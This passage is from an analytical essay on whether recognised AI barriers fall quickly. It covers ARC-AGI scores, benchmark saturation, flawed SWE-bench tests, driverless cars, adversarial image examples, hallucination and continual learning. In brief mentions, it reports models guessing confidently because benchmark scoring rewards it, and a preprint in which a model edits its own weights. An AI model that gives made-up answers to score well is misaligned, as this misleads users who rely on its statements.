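There is clearer evidence that effort aimed at a test can raise the score without any change to the model. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a harness in which the model writes a game's rules as a program, compares the program's predictions with what happens, and uses the program to plan. They reported scoring 99% on the published games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, gives Opus 4.8's official score as 1.5%. ARC Prize hasn't verified the 99%, and the published games may be easier than the unpublished ones. The team also reran games that had low scores with a stronger model and kept the better result. But if the score is even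 roughly right, models available in July already had much of the ability the games require, and lacked a good procedure for using it.

General improvement probably explains more of the rise on the other tests. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) followed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google across 52 benchmarks and found that scores on tests of the same kind of reasoning usually rose together. We would expect this if the models were getting better at reasoning, but it would be a coincidence if separate teams were working on each test. Results on ARC-AGI-2 also support this explanation. The best of thousands of contest entries aimed directly at its puzzles scored 24%, while general models later exceeded 90%. But the contestants had far less computing power, so this is a poor measure of what focused work would have achieved with the same money.

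The two kinds of effort also overlap. Companies trained reasoning systems to be useful for mathematics and programming, and those systems also did well on grid puzzles. ARC Prize's results, in turn, gave companies a public reason to care about grid puzzles. In November 2025 ARC Prize announced that five leading AI companies were sponsoring the development of ARC-AGI-3, so those companies knew about the next target before it was finished.

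### How many benchmarks wear out?

Famous tests are again a biased sample, but two studies looked at larger sets, using different definitions of success.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text-based benchmarks for saturation, the point at which a test no longer separates the best systems from one another. They took the gap between the best model's score and the fifth best, and divided it by the gap's standard error, which is roughly how much it would vary by chance:

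R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 if the two scores are identical and falls towards 0 as the gap becomes too large to be chance. Akhtar and colleagues counted an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached it.

That total is sensitive to how the researchers calculated the standard error. They replaced the number of questions in the usual formula with its square root, so that a few very large benchmarks wouldn't dominate the results. Suppose a test has 400 questions, the best model scores 90% and the fifth best scores 86%. The saturation index is 0.86 (high) using the square root, but 0.05 (low) using the full number. When the researchers recalculated the index with the full number, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their order from most to least saturated was much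 the same. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the finding that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated.

Older benchmarks were only slightly more likely to be saturated. Of those released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, a difference that could easily be chance. If the figures are right, many benchmarks become saturated within two years, and many of the others last a long time. But the sample may hide some of the effect of age. Most benchmarks were included because companies had used them in several reports, and Deveci and Ataman found that companies tend to stop reporting a test once their models do well on it. Old tests that were saturated quickly may therefore be missing.

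Keeping the questions secret made no measurable difference either, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to show much. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of the formula, in which more questions mean a smaller standard error and so a lower index.

Deveci and Ataman used a simpler standard and checked whether any model had scored at least 80%. Models had done so on 27 of their 52 benchmarks. Of the other 25, 15 dated from 2025, eight from 2024 and two from earlier years. Deveci and Ataman concluded that models had passed nearly all benchmarks from before 2025, which overstates their result. Models still scored below 80% on ten of those, so even if all 27 passed benchmarks were from before 2025, the pass rate would be 27 out of 37, or 73%. The claim is much closer to the truth for benchmarks from before 2024, since only two of those had not been passed.

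The two definitions can give opposite results. If the top five models score between 81% and 97% on a large test, at least one has passed it by the 80% standard, but the test still separates the models well. On the day ARC-AGI-3 came out, the leading models all scored below 1%. The index, applied mechanically, would have rated the test as highly saturated because those scores were too close to tell apart. Akhtar and colleagues call this "stagnation" and say it shouldn't count as saturation, but their index doesn't distinguish the two because it uses the best score achieved so far in place of the highest possible score.

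Neither standard shows mastery, which is the ability to reliably do what the test is supposed to measure. Five models can have indistinguishable scores because they have all mastered the task, because they all have the same gap in their abilities, or because the test has too few questions to show their differences. A benchmark's resistance to saturation can also end. Akhtar and colleagues named ARC-AGI as an expert-made benchmark that had resisted saturation for a long time, but by the time they presented the work in 2026, models were scoring above 90% on its first two versions.

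### Tests that start just out of reach

Benchmark designers want their tests to be useful soon, so they leave out tasks that current systems can already do, and they have little reason to include tasks on which every system will score zero for the next 20 years. A typical new benchmark therefore tests abilities slightly beyond those of the best models. Rapid progress on such benchmarks is good evidence that AI is improving, but weak evidence about how long AI will take to overcome barriers that nobody chose with current models in mind.

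Choosing questions that current models fail can also exaggerate the early gains. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam tried candidate questions on leading models and rejected those the models answered correctly. A model with a 10% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly would get about 100 right, and the organisers would reject those. If the model then tried the remaining 900 again, it would get about 90 right, so its score would rise from zero to 10% without any improvement in the model.

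The same effect makes it harder to interpret a collapse in scores on a new version of a test. ARC Prize wanted ARC-AGI-2 to be hard for the systems that had done well on ARC-AGI-1, so o3's fall from 53% to 3.0% is partly a result of how ARC Prize chose the puzzles. But people could still solve them without training, so ARC Prize hadn't simply made everything harder. The weakness that Chollet described in 2019 had probably shrunk by early 2025 but not disappeared.

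Each version of ARC-AGI has lasted less time than the one before. This is some evidence that recognised barriers fall quickly, but the three tests aren't independent cases. The same kind of reasoning training raised scores on all of them, and companies were already spending heavily on it when the second and third versions appeared.

### What a passing score is worth

Software engineering is useful for checking test results against real work, because projects have maintainers who decide which changes to accept. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model has to edit the project's code, and automatic tests check the result. The best scores rose from about a third in August 2024 to about 80% by the end of 2025.

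Akhtar and colleagues use this benchmark to illustrate how faults in a test can cause a plateau. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or a sixth of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. The faulty tests can lower a capable model's score, while prior exposure can raise a score, because a model that remembers the original repair can pass a test that demands a detail the problem never mentioned. Correcting for both requires checking the problems one by one, and OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability.

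Even a sound automatic test leaves out much of what maintainers care about. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes written by AI systems dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. In 2026, METR published an estimate that maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. The estimate allows for the maintainers' strictness, since they also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had accepted. In an earlier METR study of 18 tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38%, but none of its work was ready to use without editing.

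The comparison may be harsh on the AI systems, because they had one attempt, while human programmers usually revise a change after a maintainer criticises it. In the earlier study, METR estimated that a person would need about half an hour to bring a passing change up to standard, far less than starting from nothing. The scores therefore reflected a real improvement, but a score of 80% greatly overstated the share of programming problems that no longer needed a person.

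Mathematics provides better evidence that the ability goes beyond the test. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem about networks. A model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had found, and mathematicians can check a proof. But in the same month, Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, although the test's games took members of the public only about ten minutes each.

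## Which AI barriers have outlasted heavy investment?

Researchers have worked for years on driverless cars, image classifiers that can be fooled by tiny changes to a picture, and false statements by language models, but they haven't fully solved any of these problems. These examples are famous for lasting, so they can't be used to estimate how common such barriers are, but they can show why some barriers last and whether work on them has made slow progress or none.

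### Driverless cars

In March 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert. Congress wanted a third of the military's ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015, and DARPA offered $1 million for completing the 142-mile course. No vehicle finished, and the best travelled about seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, and the winner, Stanford University's Stanley, took just under seven hours. Six vehicles finished a third contest in 2007, held in a mock town where they had to obey traffic rules and avoid other cars.

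The barrier fell in 19 months by the original test, but self-driving cars took far longer to start carrying the public. Google began its self-driving project, now Waymo, in 2009. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use the technology within five years. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Neither happened. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, 15 years after Stanley's win.

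Lack of money didn't hold back self-driving. Bloomberg reported in 2022, citing the consultancy McKinsey, that companies had put about $100 billion into it. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on its subsidiary Cruise and stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, a year after one of them dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Waymo (2026) announced that it had raised another $16 billion. Its parent company, Alphabet, supplied $13 billion of that, according to Claims Journal (2026).

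Waymo has grown quickly since then, from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026 (Claire Yubin Oh, Sherwood News). On 1 September it was operating in 13 metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). In early November, the research company Sacra estimated that it had about 4,000 vehicles in 14 cities and was providing more than 500,000 trips a week. The company is aiming for a million rides a week by the end of 2026 (InsideEVs, *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*), so it may miss another forecast. Half a million rides a week is 26 million a year, about 0.2% of Uber's 13.5 billion trips in 2025 (Liberal.gr, *Waymo*).

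The safety record is good by the available measures. Waymo's own analysis of 127 million driverless miles, up to September 2025, estimated that its cars had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had in the same places. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analysed the figures that Waymo filed with California's regulator for the third quarter of 2026. Waymo reported 201 collisions, including any contact, however minor, in 33.3 million miles. That is 6.0 per million miles, compared with about ten in the previous quarter. The cars drove nearly half of those miles without a passenger, but collisions per ride also fell, by about 29%.

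Waymo's remote staff still help its cars. They assisted stopped vehicles 161,824 times in the quarter, about four times per 100 rides, and the rate per mile didn't improve on the previous quarter. The company also kept its cars off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July. Federal agencies have been investigating how the cars behave around school buses, and police officers and firefighters in San Francisco have sometimes had to deal with stalled ones. Waymo's cars can replace a driver in the places the company has prepared for, but nobody has built a car that can drive everywhere a person can.

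### The cost of the last failures

A self-driving car that makes a serious mistake every 10,000 miles is fine for a demonstration but far too dangerous for the public. Each further improvement takes longer, partly because engineers have to wait for failures to learn from. If they need to see a fault ten times to understand it, a fault that happens every 1,000 miles takes about 10,000 miles of driving, while one that happens every ten million miles takes about 100 million. Engineers also tend to fix the common faults first, which leaves many rare situations that may have little in common.

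Proving that a failure is rare takes even more driving. Suppose serious failures happen at random, at an average rate of r per mile. Then:

chance of no failure in n miles = e^(−rn)

To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below r per mile, a company needs about 3/r failure-free miles. If the rate were r, the chance of driving that far without a failure would be about 5%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free miles needed |
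|---|---|
| 1 per 10,000 miles | 30,000 |
| 1 per million miles | 3 million |
| 1 per 100 million miles | 300 million |

American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so a company would need roughly the 300 million miles without a death in the table's last row to show that its cars kill people no more often than human drivers do. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this calculation in 2016 with a slightly higher death rate and got 275 million miles. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the table's requirement from 300 million miles to about 470 million.

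Waymo had driven 171 million miles by the end of 2025. At its recent pace in California alone, 300 million would take a little over two years. But the company keeps changing its software and entering new cities, so miles driven by an old version in Phoenix are weaker evidence about a new version in a Denver snowstorm. Simulation helps with situations that engineers have thought of. Less serious crashes provide evidence sooner, though a car could have few minor crashes and still occasionally make a disastrous mistake.

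Each tenfold cut in the failure rate therefore needs about ten times as many miles. With a fleet of constant size, each cut would take ten times as long as the one before. If the fleet's mileage grows tenfold every two years, which is close to the recent growth in Waymo's rides, each cut takes about two years. Likewise, in Cotton-Barratt's model, progress per year depends on whether cumulative effort keeps multiplying. Companies had only small test fleets before 2020, which helps to explain why progress looked so slow then.

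### Pictures with changes too small to notice

In December 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice could make an accurate image classifier misidentify what the picture shows. Researchers call these altered pictures adversarial examples. Security researcher Nicholas Carlini kept a list of papers about them that had 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*.

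Many researchers test their defences on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, such as cats and ships. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model still classifies correctly when a standard set of attacks may change each pixel's colour values by up to 8 steps out of 255. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard for these scores. An ordinary model on the leaderboard classifies 94.8% of unaltered pictures correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0%.

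| Year published | Best robust accuracy | Same model's ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% | 87.1% |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 89.7% |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 91.1% |
| 2021 | 66.6% | 92.2% |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 93.3% |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 93.7% |

The scores come from RobustBench, which had no better result from 2025 or 2026. That doesn't prove that researchers are stuck, because few may still be working on the leaderboard. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reported in July that its newest model was from 2024, and *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the field has moved on to language models. Scores are lower on harder image datasets. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, is 42.7%.

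One proposed reason for the slow progress is that robustness seems to require a lot of data and computing. The main defence is to train a model on altered pictures, which takes about nine times as much computing per training step. CIFAR-10 supplies 50,000 training pictures, but the record model of 2024, described in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), also used 300 million artificial ones. Its developers trained models of different sizes on different amounts of data and extrapolated the trend in robustness. They estimated that a model would need about 10³⁰ calculations to match people, which would take 25,000 leading AI chips 3,000 years. That is nearly a billion times as many calculations as their record model used.

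The projection also levelled off at about 90%, regardless of how much computing it assumed. A small study of people suggested that this happens because the permitted changes sometimes alter a tiny picture so much that its original label no longer fits. People also got only about 90% right when scored against those labels. If that estimate holds, the best model is about 16 points short of human performance, not 26, and part of the remaining barrier is a fault in the test.

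Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered pictures. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, and the robust models scored an average of 7.6 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 points lower on CIFAR-100. His comparisons covered four sets of tests, and about half used a similar design because nobody had published a score for the exact one. Theorists disagree about whether the loss is unavoidable. It has shrunk, since the average accuracy of robust CIFAR-10 models on unaltered pictures rose from 87.1% in 2018 to 91.4% in 2024, while the best ordinary models were already above 99% by 2019.

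Much of the effort went into defences that didn't work. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reported that other researchers quickly showed most proposed defences to be incorrect. Some defences on the leaderboard appeared at leading conferences and then scored below 1% in the standard tests. Even these tests can be too easy. One 2024 model scored 75.3% on them, which would be the record, but a stronger evaluation lowered its score to 73.1%.

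Ordinary testing can't replace adversarial evaluations. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* points out that a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that happens once in a billion tries. An attacker searches for that failure, so its rarity gives little protection.

The number of papers on adversarial examples makes the investment look heavier than it was. The record model needed somewhat more than 10²¹ calculations, while outside estimates for training GPT-4 are about 2 × 10²⁵, thousands of times as many. The problem has outlasted more than a decade of academic research, but that research has received far less money than driverless cars. Adversarial examples are therefore good evidence that many researchers can work on a precisely defined problem without solving it, but weaker evidence about what a company could do with billions of dollars.

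### False statements by language models

A language model that lacks a fact often makes up something plausible but false, which researchers call a hallucination. Joshua Maynez and colleagues were already classifying such errors in machine-written summaries in 2020. AI companies don't publish what they spend on the problem, but they have a strong commercial reason to solve it.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, gives an example from May 2025. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

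Their explanation begins with the errors that pretraining produces. They compared writing a true statement with the seemingly easier task of recognising one. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are plausible errors. A language model can take this test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. Kalai and colleagues proved that:

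share of errors the model writes ≥ 2 × (share of the test it gets wrong) − (valid statements / plausible errors) − δ

The last two terms are usually small, because there are 364 wrong birthdays for every right one and pretraining tends to reduce δ, the model's miscalibration. So if a model would get 10% of the test wrong, about 20% or more of what it writes will be errors, even if its training text contained none.

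Birthdays are especially difficult because they follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen. If many birthdays appear only once in the training text, many others probably don't appear at all. This idea goes back to Alan Turing, and it implies that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

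Other errors have different causes and may be easier to remove. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, usually because it processes text in chunks instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning system from the same company, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Hallucination is therefore at least partly a collection of problems, and a method that solves one may not help with another.

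Hallucination isn't mathematically inevitable, because a model that always replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood. Developers could train models to give that answer when they are unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because of how tests are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might give it less credit than a partly false answer.

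Kalai and colleagues proposed adding a stated confidence threshold, t, to existing tests. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. If a model is 80% sure, its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1, so it should decline to answer. At 95%, the expected score is half a point. This argument about incentives is persuasive, but Kalai and colleagues didn't show experimentally that models would hallucinate much less if companies trained them for tests with the new scoring.

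The effect of abstaining is clear in results that OpenAI published with the paper, from a test of short factual questions called SimpleQA.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-thinking-mini, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers because it declined to answer much less often.

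A similar change is visible in AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 questions from the company Artificial Analysis that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 88% of the time instead of declining. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, did so about 50% of the time. Both models answered a little over half the questions correctly, so wrong answers fell from about 40% of all questions to a little over 20%. Google reduced hallucination considerably within months, mainly by making the model guess less. Users still couldn't get the missing facts, but the model was more likely to say it didn't have them.

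### Why these barriers last

All three problems demand very low failure rates. This is obvious for cars, and a lawyer can't rely on a model that invents one citation in a hundred. Image classifiers, whose robust accuracy is still below 75%, need low failure rates because a classifier fails on a picture if the attacks find even one altered version that it gets wrong. A picture in CIFAR-10 consists of 3,072 colour values, and the attacks may change each one slightly, which allows more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ versions of a typical picture. A classifier could therefore be right on nearly every version of every picture and still have a robust accuracy of zero.

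Open-ended conditions explain less of why these barriers have lasted. Self-driving cars meet situations that no engineer has listed, and people can ask a language model about anything. But the CIFAR-10 test has a fixed set of pictures, ten possible answers and an exact limit on how much each picture can be altered. This precise definition makes progress easier to measure, yet the problem has remained unsolved for more than a decade.

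The goals have also changed, often because of earlier success. Once self-driving cars could cross a desert, engineers took on a mock town, then suburbs, freeways and new climates. Research on adversarial examples has moved from images to language models, where the aim may be to prevent "harmful" answers. Rando and colleagues argue that this problem is harder to define, solve and measure than the earlier one, and warn that another decade of work may produce little real progress. "Hallucination" also has more than one meaning. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an influential earlier theory by Kalai and Santosh Vempala has no notion of truth beyond the source of the training text. Under its definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even a true one.

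### Slow progress or no progress?

An optimist can reasonably say that all these barriers are falling. Waymo's rides increased tenfold in 22 months, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 30 points in six years, and newer language models give fewer wrong answers. On this view, progress required fixing thousands of separate failures, and the mistake was to expect a single breakthrough. This argument is most convincing for driverless cars, where the same general approach has kept improving and more driving exposes more faults.

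This argument is less convincing for image classifiers. If Bartoldson and colleagues are right, continuing with present methods would require an impossible amount of computing, so researchers need a better idea, and past gains are little help in predicting when they will find one. Hallucination is somewhere in between. Developers can reduce false answers now by accepting more refusals, but a model that answers nearly everything and is nearly always right would need far more knowledge or reliable ways of looking things up. Search tools help, although current scoring still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing.

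Driverless cars refute the claim that every recognised barrier falls within about six months of serious effort. They may also count against "a few years", depending on which goal is used. Completing the desert race took 19 months, launching a public service without a driver took 11 years from the start of Google's project, and driving anywhere a person can is still unsolved.

The long wait for self-driving cars was easier to predict than the missed forecasts suggest. Companies testing in California had to report how often a human driver took over. Google's cars averaged about 1,200 miles between interventions in 2015, and Waymo's about 11,000 in 2018. Companies had some freedom in what they reported, so the numbers are rough. But someone who extended the trend in early 2019 would have expected the distance to reach half a million miles in about 2023 or 2024, while Musk was then predicting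 a million robotaxis for 2020. Half a million miles is roughly how far Americans drive per police-reported crash.

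## Is continual learning yielding to the effort now aimed at it?

Continual learning, the ability to keep learning from new experience without losing earlier skills, is a current test of how quickly focused effort overcomes a recognised barrier. Researchers have named it as a barrier, and companies are working on it. In 2025, three well-known people commented on how hard it would be to solve, and one of them predicted a solution in 2026.

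A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, explains that a product such as Claude can seem to remember a user because it stores information from past chats and looks it up later, without any change to the model itself.

### Why new learning overwrites old learning

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the main obstacle to continual learning, known as catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. They taught a small neural network sums that included the number one, then trained it on sums that included two, and it quickly lost the ability to do the first set.

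It happens because the same weights serve many purposes. Imagine a tiny network with two inputs, each on or off, and one weight for each input. Its output is the sum of the weights whose inputs are on.

1. Both weights start at 0. In the first task both inputs are on, and the right answer is 2. Training raises the two weights equally, to 1 each, and the network now gets the task right.
2. In the second task only the first input is on, and the right answer is 0. The network answers 1, so training lowers the first weight to 0. It doesn't touch the second weight, because that input is off.
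3. When the first task comes back, the network answers 0 + 1 = 1 instead of 2.

The network could have solved both tasks with weights of 0 and 2. It forgot the first task because the second round of training didn't take that task into account.

IBM sorts the older remedies into three families. Replay, one of the three, mixes old examples with the new ones. If training alternates between the two tasks above, the second weight rises from 1 to 1.5, then 1.75, and so on towards 2, while the first keeps returning to 0. This works, but the developer has to keep the old data and train on it again.

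Other methods protect the weights that mattered for earlier tasks. The best known, elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, makes those weights slower to change. In the example, both weights matter equally to the first task. A penalty for moving the first weight might stop it halfway, at 0.5. The network would then get both tasks wrong, answering 1.5 instead of 2 on the first and 0.5 instead of 0 on the second.

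The third family of methods adds capacity. A new weight of −1, active only during the second task, would correct that answer without affecting the first task, but this requires some way to identify the current task. A popular version for language models, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model. Transformer reports that LoRA works for small updates but not for large changes of skill.

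These remedies can already be useful in narrow settings. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested continual-learning methods on five years of Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations. The methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with other approaches. But factory staff know when they have introduced a new product, while a model talking to millions of people gets no clear signal that its task has changed.

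### Three dated positions

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". He saw no obvious way to build continual learning into current models and didn't expect it within the next few years. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. By that standard, an AI video editor would understand his preferences after six months as well as a human editor would.

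Someone who had worked on the forecast *AI 2027* replied to the essay, putting the even-odds date at the end of 2028 because they expected AI to be speeding up research by then. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that current systems were worse than people at judging their own work and at learning from few examples, but were improving at both. He guessed that companies weren't trying harder to make deployed models learn because they could make easier gains elsewhere. If he was right, continual learning was a recognised barrier in mid-2025 but not yet the target of much focused effort.

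Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems", according to Transformer, though the quoted remark gives no deadline. Sholto Douglas, his colleague at Anthropic, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026) traces this prediction to the podcast No Priors, whose episode notes list Douglas among the guests giving predictions for 2026. The two men may have known about unpublished results, but they work for the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent researchers would be.

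Patel and Douglas could both turn out to be right. Patel expected companies to release "a broken early version" long before AI learned as people do, and Douglas might have found an early version satisfying. Douglas didn't specify in the quoted prediction what he would have accepted.

### Methods that change the weights

Google has published the most discussed work. Its Titans design, from December 2024, attaches a small memory network to a larger model. The memory network updates its weights as it processes text, with larger updates when the text is surprising. In November 2025 the same researchers published Nested Learning, a broader theory of how to combine fast and slow learning, along with a model called Hope.

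The forum essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* explains how Hope differs from an ordinary transformer, which works at two extreme speeds. A transformer's attention mechanism, which relates each word to the others in the text, adapts at once but keeps nothing after the text is gone, while its weights last but don't change after training. Hope adds speeds in between by updating some blocks of weights after short stretches of text and others less often. The fast blocks should pick up new information while the slow ones preserve what the model already knows.

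In one experiment, models had to learn to translate two languages with little written material, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. An ordinary model reading the material in its context lost the first language when it moved to the second. A model with three levels of the new memory blocks nearly matched the result for learning one language alone. This is direct evidence of less forgetting, but the work was small-scale. The largest version of Hope that Google trained from scratch had 1.3 billion weights, while outsiders guess that leading models have around a trillion. Ordinary transformers also remained better at recalling details from short texts.

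Ali Behrouz, the lead author, doubted that his results were enough for full continual learning. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer that the idea wasn't new and that the method was probably just making models "forget a little bit less".

Jessy Lin and colleagues tackled the problem of shared weights more directly in October 2025 with sparse memory fine-tuning. Their model has a large bank of memory slots and uses only a few at a time. When it learns a new fact, training changes only the slots that the fact activates much more than ordinary text does. Standard training on new facts lowered the model's score on older general-knowledge questions by 89%, LoRA by 71%, and the sparse method by 11%. The sparse method taught the new facts equally well. The tests covered only factual questions, and learning a job involves much more than facts.

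Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology also developed a system for updating a model's knowledge, called Synapse. It has a second language model write news articles, questions and sample answers about new events, then trains the first model on them. The researchers tested it on invented events set between 2030 and 2035, which no model could have seen. Inc. Russia reports that Google's Gemma 3 answered 79% of questions correctly after this training, compared with 54% using an alternative method. The updated models sometimes got exact figures wrong, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and looking those up in a database worked better. The researchers haven't tested whether Synapse can keep a model up to date with real news.

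A network can also lose its ability to learn anything new, which is a different problem from forgetting. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues reported in 2023 that a network's accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th in a long series of image tasks. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly gives new random weights to a few of the network's least useful units. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have since founded a company, Oak Lab, to build systems that learn continuously from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind this method. The 2023 result doesn't establish that, because it was about learning new tasks and didn't show that the network remembered the old ones.

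The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a November 2026 preprint in which researchers from the University of Illinois and five other American universities let a model with 27 billion weights change them, using practice problems in mathematics and a programming workspace. The model's best edit raised its score on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. That edit came from a set of eight reported sessions, in which the model withdrew five of its edits. Each session began from the original weights, so the improvements didn't build on one another as they would in continual learning.

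### Do AI systems improve with experience?

Researchers published several benchmarks for continual learning in 2026. AgentCL tests whether systems remember and combine earlier work across controlled sequences of coding, research and language tasks, according to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026). That paper introduces a similar test based on AI research. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) has five sequences of 100 tasks, and lets a system write down reusable skills after each one. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses 120 series of assignments from 89 professional roles. Its definition of continual learning includes changes to stored information as well as to the weights, so a system could do well without any change to its weights.

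The most informative results come from *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026). Each of its six tasks contains patterns that a system can discover only by doing the task. In one task, the system answers 40 questions about a database with obscure labels. It should need fewer searches as it learns what the labels mean, but the database changes halfway through, and some of what the system has learned goes out of date.

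A capable model might do well on such tasks without learning anything, so the researchers also ran each system with no access to its earlier experience. They then calculated:

gain = (average score with experience − average score without it) / (highest possible score − average score without it)

If a system averages 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the highest possible score is 1, its gain is 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, or 25%. The best system's gain was also about 25%.

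| What the system kept from earlier tasks | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, in its context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Its own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Everything, in its context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Memories selected by the program Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| A playbook of lessons, using the program ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
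| Its own notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues concluded that keeping everything works better than dedicated memory systems. The table supports this for notes and playbooks, but Mem0 did as well as keeping everything. The top system clearly learned in only two of the six tasks, forecasting sales and mapping radio channels, and gained very little in three others. Systems often reached a wrong conclusion early and kept it despite feedback. The researchers didn't test any method that changes a model's weights, so the results can't show whether Hope or sparse memory fine-tuning would have done better.

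Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found even less learning. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game, 30 times. They could take notes, and only the last fifth of the games counted, so they could experiment in the earlier games without hurting their results. Their scores didn't improve and stayed far below an expert's 20 points out of 21. They also tried few of the 32 broad types of deck.

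In October, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra had achieved a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch then banned. This may not show learning from practice, because the systems receive a list of all the cards at the start and a strong model might spot the best one before playing a game.

Other tests suggest that models are quickly getting much better at learning an unfamiliar task while doing it. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* found that the speed at which leading models improve during long runs had doubled about every three months. ARC Prize interprets Astra's low action counts on ARC-AGI-3 as evidence that it needed less experience of the games than people did. The evidence that models can carry what they learn into later tasks is weaker.

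### Could long contexts and notes be enough?

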